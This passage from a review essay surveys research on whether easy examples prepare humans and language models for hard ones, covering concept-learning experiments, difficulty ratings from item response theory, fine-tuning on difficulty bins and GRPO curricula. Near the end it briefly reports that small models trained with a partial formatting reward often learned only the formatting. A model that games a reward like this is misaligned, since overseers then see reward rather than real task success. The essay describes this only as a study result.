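Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter (2023), in *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning*, showed adults drawings of physical scenes in two categories and asked for the rule that separated them, such as whether a pile of objects is stable or whether two objects will collide. Placing similar scenes next to each other helped people learn the rule when the scenes came from different categories, but hindered learning when they came from the same one.

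This is probably because two similar scenes from different categories differ in only a few ways, one of which must be the rule, whereas two similar scenes from the same category share dozens of features, most of them irrelevant. The four-year-olds had a different problem, because they had to notice the symmetry before they could consider it as the rule. When both examples come from the same category, similar ones may therefore help a learner who can't yet see the relation, while dissimilar ones may help a learner who sees too many possible rules.

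### Learning which feature matters

Easy cases can also teach a learner which features to attend to. Training on an easy version of a discrimination often gives better results on the hard version than training for the same time on the hard version. Psychologists call this the easy-to-hard effect. Ivan Pavlov reported in the 1920s that dogs could learn to tell apart two similar shades if they began with very different ones, but failed if they began with the similar pair. Lawrence first studied the effect systematically in 1952, with rats that had to tell levels of brightness apart.

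Lawrence thought that the easy version draws the animal's attention to the dimension that matters. If so, starting easy should help most when the learner doesn't already know which dimension that is. *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?* (Pashler and Mozer, 2012) provides good evidence for this in university students. In each experiment, one group started with exaggerated differences that gradually shrank, and the other practised on the small differences throughout. Both groups then took the same hard test.

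| Task | Did people know which feature mattered? | Test score after an easy start | Test score after hard practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tone longer or shorter than half a second? | Yes | 67.8% | 66.1% |
| Is a line long or short? | Yes | 75.8% | 74.9% |
| Is a cartoon demon from the Old World or the New World? | No | 69.0% | 49.0% |

Starting easy made no significant difference with the tones or the lines. In another experiment with lines, the group that started easy did slightly worse, though this difference could be due to chance. The demons differed in horn height, eye size, brightness and whether they had a nose, and only horn height predicted where they came from. The horn heights were as close together as the line lengths in one of the earlier experiments, but the second group was still guessing after 480 practice trials on small differences.

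Pashler and Mozer repeated the experiment with horn heights two and a half times further apart, in case the original hard practice had been so hard that any alternative would have beaten it. Starting easy still helped a great deal. But the benefit doesn't always last. When people judged how saturated a colour was while its hue and brightness also varied, those who started easy did better at first but lost the advantage once feedback stopped.

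Other researchers attribute the easy-to-hard effect to gradual changes in how learners perceive the dimension. If they are right, an easy start could help even someone who already knows what to attend to. The experiments with tones and lines showed no sign of this, although each participant trained for less than an hour. Church, Mercado and colleagues (2019), in *Easy-to-hard effects in perceptual learning*, found that the effect also depends on how easy the first trials are.

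An easy start can even do harm if something other than the relevant feature makes the first cases easy. Pashler and Mozer describe a method in which a teacher colours one unfamiliar letter red and another green, then slowly removes the colours. The learner can get every early answer right without looking at the letters' shapes. A careful study with pigeons found this less effective than ordinary trial and error, and Pashler and Mozer note that the same procedure is famous for slowing learning down. Similarly, someone who learns "toxic" only from comments full of swear words may end up looking for swear words, so people also have the salience problem described in the second view.

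### How far human learning transfers

Each of these mechanisms works under conditions that an experimenter arranged, and without those conditions people often fail to apply what they have learned to new tasks. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) recount that more than a century ago Woodworth and Thorndike trained people extensively to judge the area of rectangles, which did not help them judge the area of other shapes. In later studies, people solved a puzzle more easily after seeing one with an analogous solution, but it was hard to rule out that hints from the researchers explained the benefit.

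Thalmann and Schulz (2025) review cases where learning transfers to new tasks and cases where it doesn't. Seven-month-old infants who hear syllables in an ABA pattern recognise the same pattern in new syllables. Adults who had separately practised a steadily rising pattern of rewards and a repeating one could handle the sum of the two at the first attempt. But in many studies of cognitive training, people improve greatly on one memory task and not at all on very similar ones. Thalmann and Schulz propose that learning transfers when two tasks share representations, as the flute and the piano share musical notes, and that using the same mental process in both isn't enough.

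People also rely too heavily on simple rules. In one experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe, people and rats learned a category that no simple rule could capture, because it depended on two features together. With enough training, both learned it equally well, but on new cases the rats did about as well as before and the people did substantially worse. People also tend to treat a curve as a straight line when they learn how one quantity depends on another. This may matter little within the range they have seen, but the error can grow quickly outside it.

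Dekker and colleagues measured transfer without giving people verbal hints. Their 605 participants had to drag a cartoon pirate to the right place in a circular arena in response to one of five shapes in one of five colours. In one version, colour and shape determined the horizontal and vertical position, and in the other they determined the angle and the distance from the centre. In each of 14 rounds, people practised with feedback on 9 of the 25 combinations and then placed the other 16 without feedback. The new combinations were no more intricate than the practised ones, but people could place them correctly only by combining what they had learned about colour with what they had learned about shape.

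The first experiment varied which nine combinations people practised on. The second experiment always used one colour in every shape and one shape in every colour, and varied only the order. The table shows the share of participants whose placements of new combinations in the second half of the experiment fitted the intended system better than random placement would.

| Practice | Grid layout | Circular layout |
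|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one feature changes at a time | about 74% | 84% |
| Experiment 1: both features change together | 34% | 70% |
| Experiment 2: all of one feature, then all of the other | 81% | 92% |
| Experiment 2: the same combinations, shuffled | 60% | 80% |

Changing one feature at a time helped, and so did keeping each feature's examples together. For the circular layout, the differences in the table fall just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 in both experiments), but a comparison of average scores favoured the same kinds of practice. Many participants seem to have broken the problem into parts themselves. For 38%, the best explanation of their answers included a stage at which they had mastered one feature but were still guessing about the other.

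Overall, 72% of participants generalised, compared with 11% of the simple neural networks that Dekker and colleagues trained on the same task. The 72% excludes 127 participants who did not learn the practised combinations well enough. Counting them all as failing on new combinations would lower the figure to about 57%.

### Who generalises a new puzzle technique

That exclusion matters because people can extend only what they have learned. Nam and McClelland (2021), in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, studied both learning and extending with a technique from Sudoku, in which every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. They recruited 271 people after screening out those with experience of Sudoku. Participants had to work out which digit belonged in a marked cell by showing that it could go nowhere else in the same row or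 column.

A tutorial took each person through a single example, without stating a general rule or suggesting that the reasoning would work elsewhere. Each person then worked on 25 practice puzzles, with unlimited attempts and a specific explanation of every mistake. Each person's practice puzzles all used the same row or column, the same marked cell and the same small set of important digits. The final 64 puzzles changed these features in various combinations, and people had one attempt and two minutes for each.

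Only 88 of the 271 people, about a third, had learned to solve the puzzles consistently by the end of practice. They transferred the technique very well. New digits made no measurable difference. Switching between rows and columns initially reduced accuracy to 85% and increased the average time for a correct answer from about 20 to 24 seconds, but the drop in accuracy soon disappeared and the delay shrank to under a second. Nam and McClelland estimate that 93% of the successful learners were already using a correct strategy by the tenth practice puzzle, and the data fit sudden switches between strategies better than gradual improvement.

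Many of the others had found a simpler rule. Each puzzle contained two digits that appeared three times, and one of them was the answer. Nam and McClelland identified 84 people who had noticed this and apparently picked one of the two, which gives the right answer half the time. More practice may not correct such a rule, because it is right often enough to seem useful and the learner may blame the failures on carelessness.

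The results support two quite different descriptions of human learning. The 88 mastered a procedure within ten puzzles and applied it almost anywhere. But two-thirds of the participants, given the same tutorial and explanations, did not reliably master it in 25 puzzles.

### Falling back on the first rule

People who prefer simple rules can still learn complex ones, but the preference may affect what they do afterwards. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, asked 87 people to sort cartoon bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, each with two possible values, which made eight bees. A rule about a single feature, such as "short wings are good", sorted most of the bees correctly but never all. Participants saw the full set 48 times, with feedback.

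To measure how complex a person's current rule was, Rubruck and colleagues used its sensitivity:

s(f, x) = the number of features of x that would change f's answer if they were switched one at a time

If the rule is "short wings are good", only switching a bee's wings changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 1. If a bee is good when an odd number of its features have the first of their two values, every switch changes the answer and the sensitivity is 3. Participants' rules became more sensitive as they learned. They also learned the bees that fitted the simple rule sooner than the exceptions. Small neural networks trained from scratch on the same bees showed both patterns.

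The test of generalisation then hid one feature of each bee and gave no feedback. Rubruck and colleagues looked at people who had learned to go beyond the simple rule, in a task where any of the three features could serve as the basis for a simple rule. The more a person had relied on a feature during learning, the more they relied on it for the incomplete bees. People who had mastered the full rule apparently still used the simple one when a case was unfamiliar.

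This evidence is only suggestive, because just 20 people met the conditions for the analysis. Falling back on a simple rule also isn't necessarily a mistake. When a feature is missing, the full rule may give no definite answer, and a simple rule that is usually right is then a sensible guess. It would be a mistake on a hard case where the full rule does give a definite answer, but this experiment didn't include any. Still, the result complicates the fourth view, because networks and people already share a preference for simple rules, so copying people wouldn't remove the errors that preference causes.

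### What accounts for the successes

The evidence is best for the order of examples, because the experimenters controlled it. Zhao and colleagues also held the final set of examples constant. Order helps when the first cases isolate one part of the rule or make the relevant feature obvious, and these aren't always the cases people would call easiest. Even with the better order, most of Zhao's participants never stated the intended rule.

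Explanation is harder to assess. When Nam and McClelland asked people how they had solved a last puzzle, raters judged 79% of the descriptions from consistent solvers to be valid, compared with 12% from those who had been choosing between two digits. Putting a rule into words may help people apply it widely, or they may be able to describe it only because they have found it. Every participant received explanations, so the study had no comparison group without them. Most of Dekker's participants combined two features that nobody had explained, so explanation isn't always necessary.

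People may also have less need of carefully ordered examples when they get a clear explanation of what to look for. In Pashler and Mozer's experiments, starting with easy examples made a large difference when people had to find the relevant feature themselves, but none when they were told what it was. The tasks differed in other ways, so this comparison isn't a direct test.

People who had taken algebra or geometry at high school tended to do better in Nam and McClelland's experiment. Of the 40 people who had taken neither, none became consistent solvers. Each of the two subjects was associated with about ten more correct answers out of 89, while none of seven other mathematics subjects had a significant independent association with scores. Nam and McClelland suggest that people gradually learn how to learn from instructions and explanations, and that school mathematics gives them practice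 at it. But people who take algebra may differ from those who don't in many other ways, and the two subjects together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores.

Prior concepts clearly matter too, though not always in the expected form. Before the pirate task, Dekker and colleagues asked people to arrange the coloured shapes by similarity. Those who made a grid later did better on the grid layout. Only 8 of 476 people made a circular arrangement, yet participants generally did better on the circular layout than on the grid. They didn't need to have thought of colours and shapes that way before, as long as they could already tell angle from distance.

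Almost all the adults in these experiments had years of schooling and knew many concepts before they saw the few examples. A child who has seen only sums without carrying has much less prior knowledge to use, and may not discover carrying however well a teacher orders those sums. An experimenter could separate the effects of order and explanation by teaching the Sudoku technique in four ways, with simple puzzles first or in random order, and with or without an explanation of each mistake.

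## Whether the disagreement comes from how difficulty is measured

Much of the case for easy examples rests on Hase and colleagues, who found that easy questions prepare a language model for hard ones nearly as well as hard questions do. Kordi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025 and concluded that neither easy nor hard training data improves a model consistently across the range of difficulty. They suggest that their results may differ because they rated difficulty by how models perform instead of by human standards, divided it into finer levels, and covered more kinds of task. The rating method probably matters less than differences in how much training the models had already had and what each study compared their scores with.

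### Rating questions by the models that miss them

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing. It starts from a table of right and wrong answers and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Kordi and colleagues used the simplest version, the Rasch model, with language models as the test-takers:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

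A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Fitting the formula means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded answers.

The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that listed models' results on standard tests. Kordi and colleagues used six sets of questions, each with results from more than 4,300 models. If every model has answered every question in a set, ranking the questions by Rasch difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by how many models got each one wrong.

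This order hardly depends on which models supply the answers. Kordi and colleagues refitted the formula to random subsets of the models, some as small as a quarter of the full set, and each new order correlated with the original at 0.998 or higher. Newer models whose answers were not used in the ratings also did worse on the questions rated harder.

The Rasch model ignores guessing. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing should be right 25% of the time, but the formula can give 12%. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, rated several sets of questions with a version that adds a guessing rate c:

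P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

With c at 0.25, the 12% becomes 34%. Kordi and colleagues tried this and other extensions but found that the same wrong answers then had several possible explanations. One extension placed questions near the middle of the scale even though no model had answered them correctly.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) fitted three versions of the theory to the answers of over 100 models on tests in 11 languages. Difficulty was the most stable quantity across languages, which supports relying on it more than on the extra quantities. But some questions shifted under translation, so a difficulty rating may partly reflect the question's wording.

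### How far people and models agree

Kordi and colleagues compared their ratings with human measures of difficulty, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The table shows some of the highest and lowest correlations. BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, MuSR asks about long stories such as murder mysteries, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Questions | Human measure | Correlation with model difficulty |
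|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8k | Solution steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Solution steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

Most of the other correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. This question was in the hardest tenth of ARC, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do was in the easiest tenth.

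These figures probably understate how far people and models agree. Kordi and colleagues used only the hardest of the five levels of MATH and took their ARC questions from the Challenge part, whereas Hase and colleagues also included ARC's easier part. Leaving out easier questions reduces the variation in human difficulty, which tends to lower any correlation with it.

School grade and length are also rough substitutes for what people find hard. Ding and colleagues asked people directly, showing them pairs of questions and taking the majority view of five participants on which was harder. Ratings derived from models agreed with the majority on 94% of pairs from GSM8k, 74% from ARC and 73% from Winogrande, a test of common sense, where guessing would give 50% on each. But Kordi and colleagues point out that Ding's team had selected the models whose rankings best matched human judgement, which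 would raise the agreement. Many participants also said the ARC and Winogrande pairs were hard to rank.

Models hold information about how hard people find problems, whether or not it predicts the models' mistakes. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem was. On problems from American mathematics competitions, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.88 with ratings based on students' results. Probes for ratings derived from models did much worse. However, the problems came from Easy2Hard-Bench, which uses the two kinds of rating for different sets of problems, so differences between the problems might explain some of the gap.

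### Training on one tenth of the questions at a time

Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions by difficulty and divided it into ten equal bins, from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). They took seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned them on one bin at a time. They then tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine bins and recorded how much its accuracy had changed from the zero-shot baseline.

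Gains were usually largest close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, the largest model did well on the neighbouring easy bins after training on bin 0, but the benefit faded quickly and its results were poor from bin 5 upwards. On BBH, it did worse on easy questions after training on the hardest bins than with no training.

Results differed on two of the sets, ARC and GSM8k. Training on any bin of ARC changed accuracy very little on the other bins. On GSM8k, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, while the Llama models did not improve on most of them. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their gains over the baseline didn't extend further across difficulty levels than those of smaller models.

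A score below the baseline may be weaker evidence against the elicitation hypothesis than it seems. The hypothesis implies that easy examples should at least do no harm, but fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model became significantly worse, so they had to replace many of the solutions with correct ones written by models. They trained on the supplied answers for the other datasets, so similar damage may have affected those results.

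The bins may also differ in the tasks they contain. BBH is made up of many separate tasks, and one of its easiest questions is to evaluate a short logical expression. If some tasks fall mostly in the easy bins and others mostly in the hard ones, moving between bins changes the task as well as the difficulty.

### The two designs side by side

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
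| Source of difficulty ratings | Six human measures and one from four small models | Answers of thousands of models |
| Levels | Two or three | Ten |
| Main model | Llama-2-70b, with pretraining only | Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned |
| Training | Examples in the prompt, a linear probe, or a small set of added parameters | All parameters, five passes through the data |
| Examples for fine-tuning | 160 | About 76 to 1,203 |
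| Repetitions | Five selections of training data | One |
| Comparison | Zero-shot baseline and hard-trained model | Zero-shot baseline |

Switching from human to model ratings doesn't reverse the result by itself. One of the difficulty measures in Hase's study came from models, and training on easy questions still recovered most of the gap when that measure was used to separate easy questions from hard ones. Ding and colleagues got a result like Kordi's, even though two of their three question sets had difficulty ratings based on human performance. They divided questions into seven levels of difficulty, fine-tuned a model on each level separately, and found that models generally did best when the training and test questions were similarly hard.

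The number of levels explains more of the disagreement. With automatic cut-offs, Hase and colleagues compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, which are closer in difficulty than the easiest and hardest tenths. They also found weaker transfer over a larger gap in difficulty, from third-grade science to college questions, and Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies agree on this.

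The models' starting points may matter most. A few easy examples can make a large difference to a model with only pretraining. Eight worked examples raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy on GSM8k from 4.8% to 56.2%, and nearly all of this rise must come from ability the model already had. An instruction-tuned model has already learned to answer questions, so easy examples have less to bring out. Easy examples may therefore have brought out an ability in Hase's model that instruction tuning had already brought out in Kordi's.

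This explanation isn't proven. Hase and colleagues also tested a chat version of Llama-2-70b and describe their results as robust across models. But they noticed that Qwen-72B seemed to have already been trained on StrategyQA with written-out reasoning. Kordi and colleagues likewise can't rule out that their models had already seen some of the test questions. If a model has already learned from similar material, easy and hard examples may both add little.

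Kordi and colleagues also adjusted more of the model, and did so more often. With 160 examples, Hase's fine-tuning adjusted the added parameters about 12 times. Kordi and colleagues' fine-tuning adjusted the whole model about 50 times on the smallest bins and about 750 times on the largest, according to their reported settings. These counts don't measure the total change, because the size of each adjustment also differed. Still, repeated passes through a narrow set of questions give a model more opportunity to learn features that only those questions share.

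### When hard training adds only one point

Hase's main measure, the supervision gap recovered, divides the gain from easy training by the gain from hard training. This ratio becomes unstable when hard training adds little.

When hard training adds 10 points of accuracy, a one-point error in the easy-trained score changes the share recovered by 10 percentage points. If hard training adds only 1 point and easy training adds 0.8, the share recovered is 80%, but the same error would change it to −20% or 180%. The formula also gives 100% when both kinds of training lower accuracy by one point, which wrongly suggests that easy training fully succeeded.

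Kordi and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting changes in accuracy instead of a ratio. However, their figures don't show how much training on the hardest bin would have helped on other questions from that bin. They left out each model's score on its own bin because the test questions would have been the ones it had trained on. When training on easy questions adds almost nothing on ARC, training on hard ones may add almost nothing either.

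The closest substitute is to train on bin 8 and test on bin 9. On MMLU-Pro, gains are concentrated near the training bin, which suggests that training on bin 8 would prepare a model for bin 9 better than training on bin 0 would. This is better evidence against easy training than the ARC results, because on MMLU-Pro a different choice of data apparently did help.

Ding and colleagues used a third comparison, a model trained on an equally large random mixture of difficulties. The choice of comparison can turn a gain into a loss for the same easy-trained model. Suppose a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no training, 52% after easy training, 53% after hard training and 54% after training on a mixture. Hase's measure gives a recovery of 67%, Kordi's gives a gain of 2 points, and Ding's gives a loss of 2 points.

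On Ding's measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse after training on the harder questions from the mathematics competitions and GSM8k than after training on questions of mixed difficulty. Small models built for chess transferred more widely between levels of difficulty. The researchers trained only one mixed-difficulty model for each set, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### What a hundred examples can show

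Dividing a set into ten bins leaves few questions in each. MuSR has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin. ARC has 117 per bin, and GSM8k and MATH each have about 132. Only BBH and MMLU-Pro have many more, with 525 and about 1,203 per bin.

Small bins cause problems in both training and testing. Kordi and colleagues dropped two other sets from their main results because bins of fewer than 55 questions gave no meaningful sign that the models had learned the task. The MuSR bins are only slightly larger. The fine-tuned models got 84% of their training questions right on average, but this doesn't show they learned anything that applies to new questions of the same difficulty.

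In a test bin of 76 questions, each question is worth 1.3 percentage points. Suppose fine-tuning changes whether a model is right on 10% of the questions, with each change equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Chance alone could then move its score on the bin by up to about 7 points either way, at the 95% level. The range is about 5 points either way for 132 questions and just under 2 for 1,203.

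The overall pattern is more reliable than any single score because it recurs across neighbouring bins and seven models. But all the models used the same bins and random seed, so an unusual group of questions could affect them all in similar ways. Hase's experiments show that a hundred examples can bring out an ability, but a few thousand might teach a skill that transfers further. MMLU-Pro therefore deserves more weight than the four smaller sets.

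The number of examples may also affect which difficulty is best. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a limit on a fine-tuned model's error that has two main parts. One part grows as the training questions become less like the hard test questions, which favours hard training data. The other is proportional to

√(distance from the original model / number of examples)

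where the distance measures how far training has changed the model. Hard data may require a larger change, which favours easy data when examples are few. For the same distance, this part would be about four times as large with a MuSR bin as with an MMLU-Pro bin. A stronger original model needs less change, so the best training difficulty rises with its ability. On this account, there is no fixed answer to whether easy or hard data is better.

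*Every Coin Has Two Sides* found that student models trained by on-policy distillation improved substantially whether they trained on grade-school problems or very hard ones, and the two groups' average scores ended less than two points apart. Kordi's study used fine-tuning instead, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that the penalty for training at the wrong level depends on the training method.

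### Solving the harder question and missing the easier one

A single scale of difficulty can't predict every mistake, wherever the ratings come from. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired questions so that the harder one requires everything the easier one does and more. In one pair, the easier question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder question is how many windows there are if each bedroom has two.

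Their consistency score is the chance that a model gets the easier question right, given that it got the harder one right:

consistency = Σ P(easy) × P(hard) / Σ P(hard)

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency among the models tested in 2024, at 92.2%. On mathematics, it got 96.2% of the easier questions right and had a consistency of 96.8%. A model that made occasional random mistakes on easy questions would have a similar consistency, so most of GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistency could come from such mistakes rather than from finding the harder questions easier.

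Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,500 GSM8k problems, varying the mix of easy and hard ones. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, though it was higher at 80% than at 100%. Kordi and colleagues cite this as evidence that hard data generalises better. But consistency measures reliability on easy questions, while Hase and colleagues measured accuracy on hard ones, so both findings can be true.

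### An experiment that would decide the matter

An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one difference at a time. Researchers would take a large set of questions from one subject, all in the same style, and rank them by the share of people who answer correctly, then again by the share of models that do. They would divide each ranking into ten bins and reserve some questions in every bin for testing. They would fine-tune a base model and its instruction-tuned version on equally sized sets of easy, hard or mixed questions, repeating each combination with several selections of training data. They would test every model on the same hard questions.

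If the source of the ratings explains the disagreement, then in both versions of the model, easy training should nearly match hard training on questions that people find hard but fall well short on questions that models find hard. If the model's starting point explains it, the base model should gain a lot from both easy and hard training, and the instruction-tuned version should gain little from either, whichever ratings the researchers use. If distance in difficulty explains it, the advantage of hard training should grow steadily as the easy bin gets further in difficulty from the test questions, in both versions and with both ratings.

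The experiment would need far more hard questions than the existing sets contain. Suppose, as before, that exactly one of the two trained models is right on 10% of questions. Estimating the difference in their accuracy to within one percentage point would take about 3,800 hard test questions, three times as many as in the hardest bin of MMLU-Pro and 50 times as many as in the hardest bin of MuSR.

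## Whether reinforcement learning on easy problems teaches a model to solve harder ones

Hase, Kordi and their colleagues trained models on questions paired with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a model instead learns from its own scored attempts. It doesn't need to be shown how to solve hard problems, so it might progress further beyond the easy examples it trained on. But this method can only reinforce correct solutions that the model produces, and the model may never produce one for a very hard problem. Developers therefore often start with problems the model can sometimes solve, and researchers disagree about how much this helps it solve harder ones.

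### Learning from a group of attempts

Most of the studies below use a method called group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, set out how it works. The model writes several solutions to one problem, and a program checks each final answer and gives it a reward. Each solution then receives an advantage:

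advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every word of a solution gets the same advantage, so when a solution reaches the right answer by luck, training also reinforces the mistakes that led to it.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If eight succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

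A problem is therefore useful only when the group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a group is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it can learn from only about one group of attempts in 63. Training on easier problems avoids this waste, and in principle it can also raise the model's success rate on the hard problem. Suppose the hard problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about 0.1% of the time. If practice on easy problems raises its accuracy on each step to 85%, it will solve the hard problem about 20% of the time, and nearly every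 group will contain a success.

This calculation is a simple example of the third view, since mastering one level makes the next one learnable. It assumes that the model performs the steps it practised on easy problems just as well in a long chain.

### How hard the training problems should be

The table also shows why easy problems stop being useful. As a model's success rate on a problem rises from 20% to 99%, the share of informative groups falls from 97% to 15%. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) compared GRPO training on easy, medium, hard and randomly chosen examples, where the hard ones were the 10% that the original model failed most often. Training on hard examples brought gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy ones. Only the models trained on hard examples improved meaningfully on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Pikus,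 Tiwari and Ye attribute these results to the fall in informative groups as problems get easier for the model.

Pikus and colleagues report that the model kept getting a mixture of right and wrong answers on these hard examples throughout training. So their result supports training on the hardest problems that a model can still sometimes solve, and their advice to spend a limited budget on hard examples wouldn't apply to problems that it never solves. Hase and colleagues gave the opposite advice for labelled examples, which on their account only have to elicit an ability the model already has, whereas in GRPO an example stops contributing to training once the model reliably solves it.

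A schedule can keep the problems usefully difficult as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) introduces a schedule called E2H Reasoner, which sorts the training tasks by difficulty, from trivial upwards, and gradually raises the probability of drawing harder ones. Earlier schedules typically switched from easy to hard tasks after a fixed number of rounds. Some researchers doubt that the order matters so much, and *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) is about the limits of such curricula in deductive reasoning.

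Another option is to make the hard problem easier. Chen and colleagues train one copy of a model to break a problem into simpler sub-questions, and reward it when another model, given those sub-questions, solves the original problem at least once in several attempts. A second copy then trains on the original problems. When its average reward on a problem is too low, it gets the sub-questions as a hint and learns to reproduce its successful solutions without them. They found that models solved more problems when the prompt included sub-questions, which suggests that the models had much of the necessary knowledge but couldn't combine it without help.

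### Longer versions of a familiar problem

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, compared reinforcement learning on easy problems with reinforcement learning on harder ones. They used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where counting past 10 returns to 0, so 7 + 5 = 1. In each problem, they replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols to stop the model from relying on ordinary arithmetic. In half of the problems, the model was given a starting number and had to find the result of several operations. In the other half, it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

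A model with 1.5 billion parameters first learned from 2,048 worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. Some versions learned only from forward solutions, which apply the operations in order. Others learned only from backward solutions, which start from the end and undo each operation, or from both kinds. Each version then went through reinforcement learning on problems of either two to five steps or six to nine. The table shows its accuracy on new problems of six to nine steps.

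| Solutions seen beforehand | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Reinforcement learning on easy problems made the models with one method slightly worse on hard ones. It helped the models with both methods, mostly because they learned which method suited each kind of problem. Their accuracy rose from 64.3% to 91.5% on problems that gave the starting number, but only from 27.1% to 32.2% on problems where they had to find it. Training on the longer problems raised accuracy on this second kind to 94.1%.

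Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the first kind of progress strategy selection and the second strategy improvement. In their experiments, easy problems were enough for selection, but improvement required harder problems than the model had already learned from. Selection looks a lot like elicitation, because the model already had both methods and only had to choose between them.

The easy problems may have done so little because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. After training on the worked solutions, the forward-only models already solved almost every short problem of the kind that suited their method, so most groups of attempts would have contained no failures to compare with the successes. Easy problems might do more for a model that still struggles with them. The experiment used a single small model and three training runs per condition, so the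 small declines may not mean much.

### Building larger puzzles from smaller ones

In Countdown, a player combines a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with five or six.

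The models applied what they had learned to the larger puzzles. With 32 attempts per puzzle, they solved at least 94% of the four-number puzzles, 68–75% of those with five numbers and 41–45% of those with six. The smallest model's average accuracy on five-number puzzles also rose above its level before training. However, it learned to produce most types of five-number expression long before it could use them reliably.

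Larger puzzles involve more operations but may not require any new way of combining them, so Park and colleagues ran a separate test with puzzles of the same size. They removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or any four-number form built on it, such as A/(B + C) + D. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to produce the missing forms, starting with the three-number one. The original model could write expressions of these forms, but it very rarely did so on puzzles that needed them, even with hundreds of times the training budget. Knowing when to use a form is most of what it takes to solve a Countdown puzzle, and the original model showed little sign of that, so its ability to write the forms is weak support for the elicitation hypothesis.

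Puzzles of equal size were not equally hard. Take the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 with a target of 24. One solution is

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24

A language model writes from left to right, so in an expression that starts with "8 ÷ (", it has to write the division sign before working out the part in brackets. Park and colleagues call such expressions right-heavy, because most of the calculation comes after the main operation. Among four-number expressions whose main operation was division, the smallest model got 61% of its right-heavy ones correct, compared with 77% when most of the calculation came first and 88% when it was split evenly. The differences were smaller for the largest model, which got 80%, 83% and 91% correct, respectively.

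A standard way of generating Countdown puzzles would have hidden this weakness. It produces the form A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, so average scores mostly reflect performance on simple sums. Park and colleagues instead generated puzzles evenly across all the forms. The long carries that the Neural GPU failed on were similarly rare in random sums.

Their training also shows how an easy task can teach the wrong thing. A solution earned 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.9 for being right, and small models often learned only the formatting. The standard formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes differences in scale. If 15 attempts earn nothing and one earns 0.1 for its format, that attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9, the same as a correct solution would get if the other 15 earned nothing. Park and colleagues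 found that this division lowered final performance, though they don't establish that formatting was the reason. The models needed harder and more varied puzzles to learn more than the formatting.

### Practising skills separately or together

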